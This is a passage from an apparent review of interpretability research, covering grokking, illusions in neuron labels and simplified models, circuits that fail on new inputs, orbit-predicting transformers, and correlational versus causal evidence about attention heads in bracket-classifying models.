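
The result for dataset size is a less serious problem than the rising norms, which count against any account that explains generalisation by weight decay alone. Singh and colleagues stopped training after 30,000 epochs, whereas one of Varma and colleagues' networks took about 18 million to generalise from 12% of the pairs, so the networks without a teacher may have needed more time. A teacher's probabilities also carry more information than the right answers alone, so the critical dataset size need not be the same with and without a teacher.

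In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed throughout training, at levels between 0.85 and 1.15 times the one at which the network normally groks. The networks grokked at every level, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time they took. Grokking at a fixed norm is compatible with the efficiency hypothesis, because the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and so less error. But Varma and colleagues had not predicted that the delay would grow exponentially with the norm.

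Another theory, from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), predicts that grokking occurs only if the memorising solution has a much larger norm than the generalising one. On the sparse parity task, the norm was larger at the end of training than at memorisation, and no grokking occurred. Truong and colleagues, from the same research group, did observe grokking on sparse parity, so its absence must depend on the training settings as well as the task.

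Mathematical work has given parts of the hypothesis firmer support. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed how two-layer networks learn tasks like modular addition. Features that generalise are stable end points of learning when there is enough data, but with too little, the networks learn features that don't generalise. This gives a reason to expect a data threshold without assuming two ready-made circuits. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur even in ridge regression, a linear method with weight decay that has no obvious pair of competing circuits. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore poor evidence for the two-circuit account, which needs support from more specific predictions such as ungrokking.

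It is also uncertain how far this applies outside small tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets, and that researchers can produce it on other kinds of data only with artificial setups.

### A language model that loses a rule

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports a related loss in small language models trained on ordinary text. After "Sue cried because", a model should prefer "she" to "he". One model with 11.5 million parameters did so on 94% of test sentences by step 925. By step 3,500 it almost always preferred "he", although it still handled "Tom cried because" correctly. The researchers had removed nothing from the training text, whereas the dataset shrinks in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking. The result also doesn't test Varma and colleagues' hypothesis,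 because the models that lost the rule were trained without weight decay.

Li and Sreedhar propose that the rule competes with a simpler tendency to write "he", which is more common in web text. If so, the rule's survival should depend on how often the training text supports it. It survived in all nine models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with many supporting examples, and in none of the nine trained on web text.

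The researchers recorded each prediction and its pass mark before reading the relevant data. A prediction counted as unscoreable if a measurement failed its own validity check, or if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot based on the amount of data alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
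| Which rules survive in each kind of text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public models from other developers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How support in the text ranks the rules | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The model's internal preference for the rule | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the rule by reversing its evidence | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the rule by adding evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the added evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule, "a" or "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
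| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains the out-of-distribution predictions, for which Li and Sreedhar wrote 864 test items with sentence patterns that appeared in none of their earlier tests. They predicted that models that had kept the rule would still follow it, that models that had lost it would still fail, and that the rise and fall during training would reappear. All three predictions held, so the original result was not specific to its templates. But the predictions were fairly safe given that result, and the new sentences were also artificial.

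The interventions on the training text were riskier tests. TinyStories and web text differ in many ways, so the first comparison couldn't isolate the effect of support for the rule. Li and Sreedhar therefore changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories and left everything else alone. When they changed every case, all three models lost the rule. They did the same with "an" before vowels, and average accuracy fell steadily from 96% to zero as the share of changed cases rose from none to all.

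The researchers also tried the reverse, adding evidence by inserting supporting sentences into the web text. No model properly recovered the rule, even at three times the density that sustains it in TinyStories. If the amount of support alone determined whether models learn the rule, at least some of them should have recovered it. One possible reason they didn't is that the inserted names were different from those in the test, so a model could have learned about the new names without recovering the general rule. The failure also makes some of the successful predictions less impressive. For example, one was that a tiny amount of added evidence would not restore the rule, but none of the amounts tested did.

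Li and Sreedhar also failed to predict where the boundary between survival and loss would fall. They had expected the "an" rule to survive when the text contained about as much evidence for it as against it, but none of the three models reached the pass mark. Varma and colleagues' theory likewise implies that a threshold exists but does not give its location.

The evidence about what happens inside the model is weaker. Li and Sreedhar's main measure of mechanism is the gap between the log probabilities of "she" and "he", averaged over a separate set of prompts. As predicted, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in both models where the measure was valid. But a test answer counts as right when "she" has the higher probability, so the measure is nearly the same as the accuracy score. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that a single attention head in the last layer accounted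 for most of the preference in models that kept the rule. The head was not the same in every model, and the theory had not predicted which it would be.

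## Which well-supported hypotheses failed on new inputs?

Some hypotheses fitted familiar data very well but made wrong predictions about new inputs. The best-documented failures involve labels for single neurons, simplified copies of networks, autoencoder features, the circuit that chooses between two names, and a model of planetary orbits. Most of these failures refuted less than they first seemed to, and in two cases later researchers traced part of the failure to the measurement method.

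### Patterns that depended on the dataset

A common way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT's last layer, using 164,246 questions from Quora. Neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described an event, and in novels, when a character took something out of a pocket or briefcase.

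Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or were chosen at random. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and only 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators also found patterns about as often, 82% of the time, when the researchers ranked sentences along a random direction in activation space instead of by a neuron.

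Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between datasets.

The results refuted the labels as general descriptions of the neurons, but the neurons did track some things consistently. In 1.9% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairings in a single dataset, but almost never in all four. The top ten sentences were a poor guide to what the neurons tracked consistently.

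Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets, and some later researchers did. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two of those datasets. That makes the illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a neuron's highest activations could still all occur in one kind of text.

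The choice of data can also mislead researchers who simplify a network before interpreting it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. It appears to do this by computing the nesting depth in its first layer and using it to direct attention in its second.

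One study took a model trained on strings of brackets and reduced its second layer's queries and keys to the few dimensions that accounted for most of their variation. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements of the same depth, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions did badly on strings nested 11 or 12 deep, many of which the original handled correctly. The remaining dimensions recorded coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings.

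Another simplification failed in the opposite direction, making the model seem more accurate on deeply nested strings than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token, instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The problem also appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help the model repeat a word from earlier in the function. When the researchers simplified it, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no such gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right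 bracket.

These results count against the assumption that the model uses only what varies most in its activations, but not against the account of how it matches brackets. Friedman and colleagues suggest fitting the simplification to a wider range of data, but they expect this to help only in some cases, because a network may represent an important feature weakly. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they studied the retina with simple bars and grids, which could not reveal that some of its neurons respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

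A sparse autoencoder is also a simplification fitted to particular data. Earlier research had found a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim research report, reports that autoencoders trained on web text could not express this direction as a combination of a few interpretable features in a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The closest feature was coarse and worked less well than the direction itself for steering the model. An autoencoder trained on chat data did better at both expressing the direction and steering.

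In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar problem in detecting harmful intent in prompts. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features fitted familiar prompts, but did worse on new kinds of prompts than ordinary probes on the full activations. The model may have its own category that only partly overlaps with what the researchers meant by "harmful". In that case, the features would be a real finding about the model, and only their label would be wrong.

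Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 detects that a question is answerable, using varied datasets. Probes on the activations again did better than autoencoder features. Because the probes found the information in the same activations, these results are evidence that an autoencoder's features are an incomplete list of what a model represents, not that the model lacks the concept.

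### An algorithm that should have failed

Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as a three-step algorithm. The algorithm finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. One group of attention heads detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. On such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the circuit alone reproduced 87% of the average gap between the two logits.

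The algorithm should be less reliable when both names are repeated, and Wang and colleagues tested this. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share fell slightly, to 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase.

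The circuit partly predicted this result, since it implies that repeating Mary's name should hurt performance and repeating John's should not. But an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had no name left, so it should have done no better than guessing. GPT-2 still preferred the right name more than three times out of four. Wang and colleagues noted that they did not fully understand how the model handled these sentences and left the question outside their analysis.

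In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 on prompts that mention Mary two or three times and John twice. With two mentions each, the average logit gap was 2.118, or odds of about eight to one in favour of the right name. With three mentions of Mary, an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should choose John, but the model still favoured Mary.

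They also ran the original circuit alone on these prompts and found that it did better than the whole model:

| Prompt | Whole model's logit gap | Original circuit's gap | Gap with connections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | (none added) |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The circuit gave the right answer on the new prompts because the researchers had isolated it by mean-ablating every connection outside it. The original sentences repeat only John's name, so the circuit's connections to the heads that detect repetition all started from the second "John". On the new prompts, the ablation kept information about the second "Mary" from reaching those heads, so the circuit did not suppress "Mary", the right answer. Its accuracy alone could have wrongly suggested that it generalised very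 well.

Attention patterns support this explanation. In the whole model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names gave about equal attention to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gave "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. These contained the same 26 heads as the original circuit. The number of connections rose from 110 to 120 with two mentions of Mary and to 130 with three, because the extra mentions also sent signals to the heads that detect repetition. The added connections brought the circuit much closer to the model with three mentions, but only slightly closer with two. With two mentions, the original circuit's gap was 0.60 larger than the model's, and the new circuit's was 0.50 smaller.

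The algorithm is therefore wrong as a general account of how GPT-2 predicts the name. The original set of connections is incomplete for sentences where both names repeat, but the claims about what individual heads do mostly held up. It is still only partly clear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary's name comes first, and one early head attends most to whichever name appeared first.

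### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton's law of gravitation explains why the orbits are ellipses and applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

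A model with 109 million parameters was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. This accuracy seemed to support the hypothesis that the model had learned the laws of motion.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should find it easy to learn related quantities. They fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit data, to summarise its answers. Newton's formula is

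F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law for every sample.

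Two later papers disagree about what went wrong. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the failure to the fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment and also trained a linear probe to estimate the force from the activations of an unchanged copy of the original model. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

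Internò and colleagues also found that the neurons whose weights changed most during fine-tuning had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so fine-tuning did little to preserve what the model had learned about other systems. It is less clear whether narrow data can explain the strange formulas, which came from a model fine-tuned on 10,000 solar systems.

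Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also overstate what it had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the models predicted the next state well, and probes found little information about energy in their activations, with correlations of at most about 0.2. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the model learned the task then rather than in its original training.

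In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original model had not learned Newton's law and attribute this to how it was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. A linear map from its token embeddings accounted for only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates, and a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces without accurate positions.

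Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that errors would not build up. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The table gives the approximate share of variance that linear probes could explain.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

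Given two positions, the model seems to calculate something like Newton's force. Given a hundred, it seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions are better.

These figures make it harder to interpret the probe in Internò and colleagues' experiment. Its correlation of 0.91 means it explained about 83% of the variance in force. Liu and colleagues' probes explained more than that in a model that appears to work by fitting ellipses. The experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough, but reading force fairly well from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses Newton's law.

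The evidence so far is clearest against inferring that a model uses Newtonian mechanics from its accurate orbit predictions, since a model can predict orbits well in another way. It also shows that Vafa and colleagues' model did not use Newton's law when they fine-tuned it for a new task. This is a fair test if people will use the model by fine-tuning it, because the damage done by fine-tuning is then part of how the model behaves. The result is weaker evidence about what the model represented before fine-tuning.

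### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work, that nothing else is interfering, and that other parts of physics are correct. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

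When a hypothesis about a neural network fails on new inputs, the likely causes are an error in the proposed algorithm, its claimed scope or the measuring tool. GPT-2 chose the right name even when both names were repeated. The tool can hardly have been at fault there, because the researchers only had to read the output. Either the model doesn't use the algorithm, or it uses the algorithm only when one name repeats. When the isolated circuit outperformed the full model, however, Nainani and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to the tool.

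Probability theory gives a rough way to divide the blame. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 and the measuring tool has a 0.9 chance of being sound, independently of the hypothesis. A prediction that follows from both then fails. The failure rules out the case in which the hypothesis is true and the tool sound, which had a probability of 0.63. Of the remaining 0.37, only 0.07 belongs to the case in which the hypothesis is true. If the observed result was equally likely in all the remaining cases, the probability of the hypothesis falls to

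0.07 / 0.37 ≈ 0.19.

If the tool had only a 0.6 chance of being sound, the same failure would lower the probability of the hypothesis to 0.28 / 0.58, or about 0.48. A failed prediction is therefore much stronger evidence against a hypothesis when researchers have already tested the tool separately.

As a partial control, Vafa and colleagues ran their procedure on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The procedure's success shows that symbolic regression can find Newton's law when the model's predictions obey it. It doesn't show that fine-tuning leaves a large transformer's existing knowledge intact, an assumption that Internò and colleagues dispute. A transformer already known to use Newton's law would be a better control. Liu and colleagues' model with two past positions comes closest, so fine-tuning it on the same force data would be informative.

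In BERT, the top ten sentences for a random direction shared a pattern about as often as the top ten for a neuron, so finding a pattern was not good evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. Comparing neurons with random directions required no new dataset, so it could have exposed this problem before anyone tried Wikipedia or novels.

### Scoping and rescue

When a hypothesis fails on new inputs, a researcher can usually save it by restricting it to the inputs on which it worked. The restricted claim may well be true. For example, "GPT-2 discards the repeated name in sentences where only one name is repeated" fits everything that Wang and colleagues found. But if researchers can always do this, no result on new inputs will count against a hypothesis.

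Philosophers call a change *ad hoc* if its only purpose is to save a theory from a contrary result. Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect the central claims of a research programme by changing the assumptions around them. He judged these changes by whether each one also predicted something new, and whether some of these predictions turned out to be right. He called a programme *progressive* if it kept meeting this standard and *degenerating* if it only adjusted to results after the fact.

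When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the excess movement of Mercury's perihelion, but Vulcan does not exist. Both proposals were respectable in Lakatos's sense because each predicted something astronomers would not otherwise have expected. Only the Neptune proposal also met his further requirement that the prediction succeed. If Le Verrier had said only that Newton's laws do not apply to Uranus, he would have accounted for the observations without predicting anything new.

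Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn one of their criteria, being hard to vary, into a related test. They score an explanation E by

log P(x_T | E) − k(E),

where x_T is the data that researchers fitted it to and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation passes if no small change would raise its score. An added exception makes an explanation more complex, so it has to improve the fit enough to be worth including. The formula is difficult to apply to a bare restriction of scope, however, because the restricted claim gives no probability at all to the inputs it leaves out. To be compared with a rival, it has to say something about those inputs too.

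Restricting a claim is easiest to defend when the researcher stated the limits before the failure, or reported the failure along with them. Wang and colleagues scoped their claim honestly: they defined the sentences they were studying, published the test with the extra name themselves, and described what they didn't understand. Still, a circuit known to apply only to a few sentence patterns can't be used to predict what GPT-2 will do with others. The restriction becomes a way to rescue the claim if someone goes on describing the three steps as how GPT-2 identifies the recipient of a gift, and adds the restriction only when a counterexample comes up.

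Nainani and colleagues' revision restricts the claim and also has testable consequences. If every repeated name sends a signal to the same heads, repeating the name Mary should weaken the model's preference for it, and repeating it again should weaken that preference further. The logit gaps shrink in this order, but the researchers knew the gaps before they worked out the new circuits. They also chose the added connections because these brought the circuit closer to the model, so the closer match is accommodation. An easy further test would be to add more mentions of John to a prompt that already repeats Mary, which should strengthen the preference for Mary again.

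The revised explanation in the report on refusal features was also testable. If the autoencoders lacked a good refusal feature because of their training data, training on chats should have helped, and it did. This defence would be less convincing if researchers used it after every failure, because any missing feature can be blamed on the training data. For an unfamiliar kind of input, nobody may know in advance which data would be right. Researchers could avoid this problem by stating beforehand which features an autoencoder should contain, given its training data.

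Vafa and colleagues also studied models trained on moves in the board game Othello, and their revised hypothesis led to a new test. The models mostly predicted legal moves but did not seem to rely on the state of the board when adapted to new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. They proposed that the models track which moves are legal, and only as much of the board as that requires. If so, a model should treat two different boards more alike when they allow the same moves. This was true of all five types of network they tested, and also in a simpler task about moving along a line.

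Liu and colleagues' revision does similarly well. Changing the coordinates explained why one model had failed, but the resulting models still seemed to fit ellipses when they had a long context. The researchers reasoned that under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the last two, so a model restricted to two positions should learn something closer to Newton's account. Probe results supported this prediction. The researchers also expect such a model to cope better with situations far outside its training data, but present this as speculation and did not test it.

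Internò and colleagues' defence of the original model can also be tested. If narrow data caused the loss of information about speed and distance, then fine-tuning the same model on stars of many different masses should preserve more of that information and improve the predicted forces. If fine-tuning did neither, narrow data would be a much less plausible explanation.

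## Can an account predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism?

In Li and colleagues' experiments with brackets, certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule a model would apply to new ones. But when the researchers disrupted attention, some of these models followed the predicted rule more closely. In those models, the pattern predicted the rule even though it didn't produce it.

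### Two rules for brackets

Each model reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j, and c(j) for the number of closing ones. The depth at position j is

d(j) = o(j) − c(j).

The *counting rule* accepts a string of n brackets if d(n) = 0, meaning that it has equal numbers of each kind. The *nesting rule* also requires that nothing closes before it opens:

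d(n) = 0, and d(j) ≥ 0 for every j from 1 to n.

The string `(())` has depths 1, 2, 1, 0, so both rules accept it. The string `((()` ends at depth 2, so both reject it. But `())(` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0. The counting rule accepts it, and the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get every training string right with either rule. To find out which rule each model had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings that, like `())(`, satisfy only the counting rule.

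They trained 270 models, 15 for each of 18 combinations of design and training settings. The 15 models in each group differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model was at least 99% accurate on the familiar kinds of string, but on the new kind the models fell into three clusters. One cluster accepted nearly every string, as the counting rule does. Another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does, although only three models rejected them all.

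The third cluster contained 18 models that accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of those that should be rejected. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that weight decay would have removed it. If so, a part of the network with no detectable effect on familiar strings controlled the answers on new ones.

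### Heads that predicted the rule

Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head distributes attention at the end of a string, where the model gives its answer. They found two kinds of head that track depth. A *violation-detecting* head attends most to positions with negative depth, where the string has broken the nesting rule. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attends most to positions with non-negative depth. To qualify, a head had to show its pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

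| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar kind) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Brackets 3 and 4 | Brackets 3 and 4 |
| `)(((` (familiar kind) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | Bracket 1 | Brackets 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(` (new kind) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Bracket 3 | Brackets 1, 2 and 4 |

A model that tracks depth seems likely to use it, so Li and colleagues expected models with either kind of head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings rejected most of the new strings. The heads were less useful for finding all the nesting models, because 32% of those models had no such head.

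A revision of the paper also reports how well this works on models left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind.

| Basis of the prediction | Settings seen in fitting | Settings not seen in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
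| Design and training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The number of layers and the amount of weight decay were better predictors than attention when the settings were familiar, but hardly better than guessing when they were unfamiliar. Attention also added information when the settings were known. Among models with the same number of layers and weight decay, those with a depth-tracking head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely.

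The five general statistics, such as the share of attention that goes to the last tenth of the string, have nothing to do with nesting. Because they predicted the rule as well as the heads did, the result doesn't favour the account based on depth over the vaguer claim that nesting models distribute their attention differently. The researchers had also already compared the same kinds of head with the behaviour of the whole population, so the left-out models were not entirely new to them.

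### Removing the heads' preferences

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads help produce the nesting rule by forcing every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. A model could in principle still follow the rule after this ablation, because earlier work had shown that uniform attention is enough to check nesting.

They then grouped the models by how their heads behaved on the new strings. After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected if those heads help apply it, whereas models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. Yet the two kinds of head were about equally good predictors of whether a model followed the nesting rule. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had smaller effects in the same directions.

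The grouping matters because some heads behaved differently on familiar and new strings. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% no longer did so reliably on new ones. A quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation-detecting, though none switched the other way. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. The reversal therefore applies to heads that match signs on the new strings, and many of the heads used for prediction may well have supported the rule.

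Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24. This may be partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much, so random variation kept the correlation low. Even so, a researcher who had tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered, when they mattered a lot on new strings.

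The result was different in the experiment on forming questions, which used 79 larger, six-layer models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The predictive sign was an early attention head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb, and 59 models had one. The reported figures imply that 45 of these 59 models (76%) mostly applied the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without the head (40%). Finding the head therefore only modestly raises the probability that a model mostly applies the rule, from 67% across all the models to 76%.

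Ablating these heads had almost no effect. Average use of the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences rose by 0.2 percentage points with one kind of ablation and fell by 0.7 with another, and neither change was statistically significant. All 59 models remained perfect on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

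### Signs with a common cause

A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Pushing the needle back up would not change the weather. In the bracket models, the common cause may be whatever in training leads a model to compute depth. A model that computes depth can apply the nesting rule, and it may also develop sign-matching heads as a by-product.

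Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. They say the heads might instead malfunction on new strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common.

A component can be a good sign of a behaviour even if it weakens that behaviour, because the two can have a common cause. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of 1,000 models compute depth, and that sign-matching heads are common among these models and rare among the others.

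| Does the model compute depth? | Does it have the head? | Number of models | New strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 90% |
| No | Yes | 25 | 0% |
| No | No | 475 | 0% |

Models with the head reject 75% of the new strings on average, and models without it reject 16%. The head is therefore a strong sign that a model has learned the nesting rule. But among the models that compute depth, those with the head reject 80% of the new strings and those without it reject 90%. If the head causes that difference, removing it would raise the rejection rate from 80% to 90%.

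The relation between the head and the rule exists across many models and depends on their training, so nobody could discover this sign by studying one model, which either has the head or doesn't. Researchers who use the sign on a new model have to assume that its training was similar enough for the relation to hold. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under unfamiliar settings, which suggests that the relation weakens when this assumption is less secure. Li and colleagues expect such signs to be harder to find in larger models, where single heads and random variation probably matter less.

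Some signs seem to survive large changes in training. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare their approach to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease long before they understood the biology. They trained many image classifiers on one set of categories, then tested how well the networks' internal features distinguished categories not seen in training. Models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar images could differ greatly on this test.

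The best signs of poor performance were in the shape of the cloud of activations that images of one category produce. For example, networks did worse on new categories when these clouds varied in fewer effective dimensions. Chou and colleagues then examined 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer, more accurate one trained with a different recipe. When the older version had the geometry associated with better performance on new categories, it tended to do better on them, despite its lower accuracy on familiar ones.

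This helps someone choose between two networks, but it doesn't show what to change in the worse one. Artificially spreading out that network's activations might improve it, or it might have no effect, just as moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather.

### The case for intervention

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. They use a hierarchy of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusals as their example:

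- *Association*: Do certain activations tend to occur when a model refuses a request?
- *Intervention*: Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- *Counterfactual*: On a particular prompt where the model complied with a harmful request, would different activations have made it refuse?

Activations and refusals can occur together because the activations cause the refusals or because something earlier in the network causes both. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to assert more than the evidence supported.

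The difference matters most to someone who wants to change a model. An engineer who knew only the correlation might try to make the bracket models follow the nesting rule more closely by strengthening the sign-matching heads. Based on the ablations, this would probably make the models follow the rule less closely.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that researchers need to know why a method works to know when it will stop working. Success on one test is good evidence of success elsewhere only if it could not have come from a different internal mechanism that would fail elsewhere. The same argument applies to interventions. If replacing some activations changes the output, those activations are enough to change it under the tested conditions, but other parts of the network might have the same effect.

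Li and colleagues accept that the attention heads they identified fail the usual causal tests. They reply that one can demonstrate understanding of a network either by controlling it or by simulating it. Their interpretation was good enough to forecast what many models would do, and they take the instrumentalist view that forecasting is a legitimate aim whether or not the heads are the mechanism. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the bracket experiments, had already challenged the idea that intervention is the only basis for explaining behaviour.

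They also argue that causal results are often less decisive than they appear. Several accounts of a mechanism may fit the same ablation result, and telling them apart can take many precise and expensive experiments. Effects may also change with the data, as they did in the bracket models. Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the ablated part doesn't matter.

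Causes can still be good predictors. Huang and colleagues found that the most robust predictors of correct answers in language models were features with a distinctive causal role.

### When interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with simple geometry. Suppose that a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers lying within a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. If a researcher combines the first number of one with the second number of the other, the result is (r, r), which is

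√(r² + r²) = r√2

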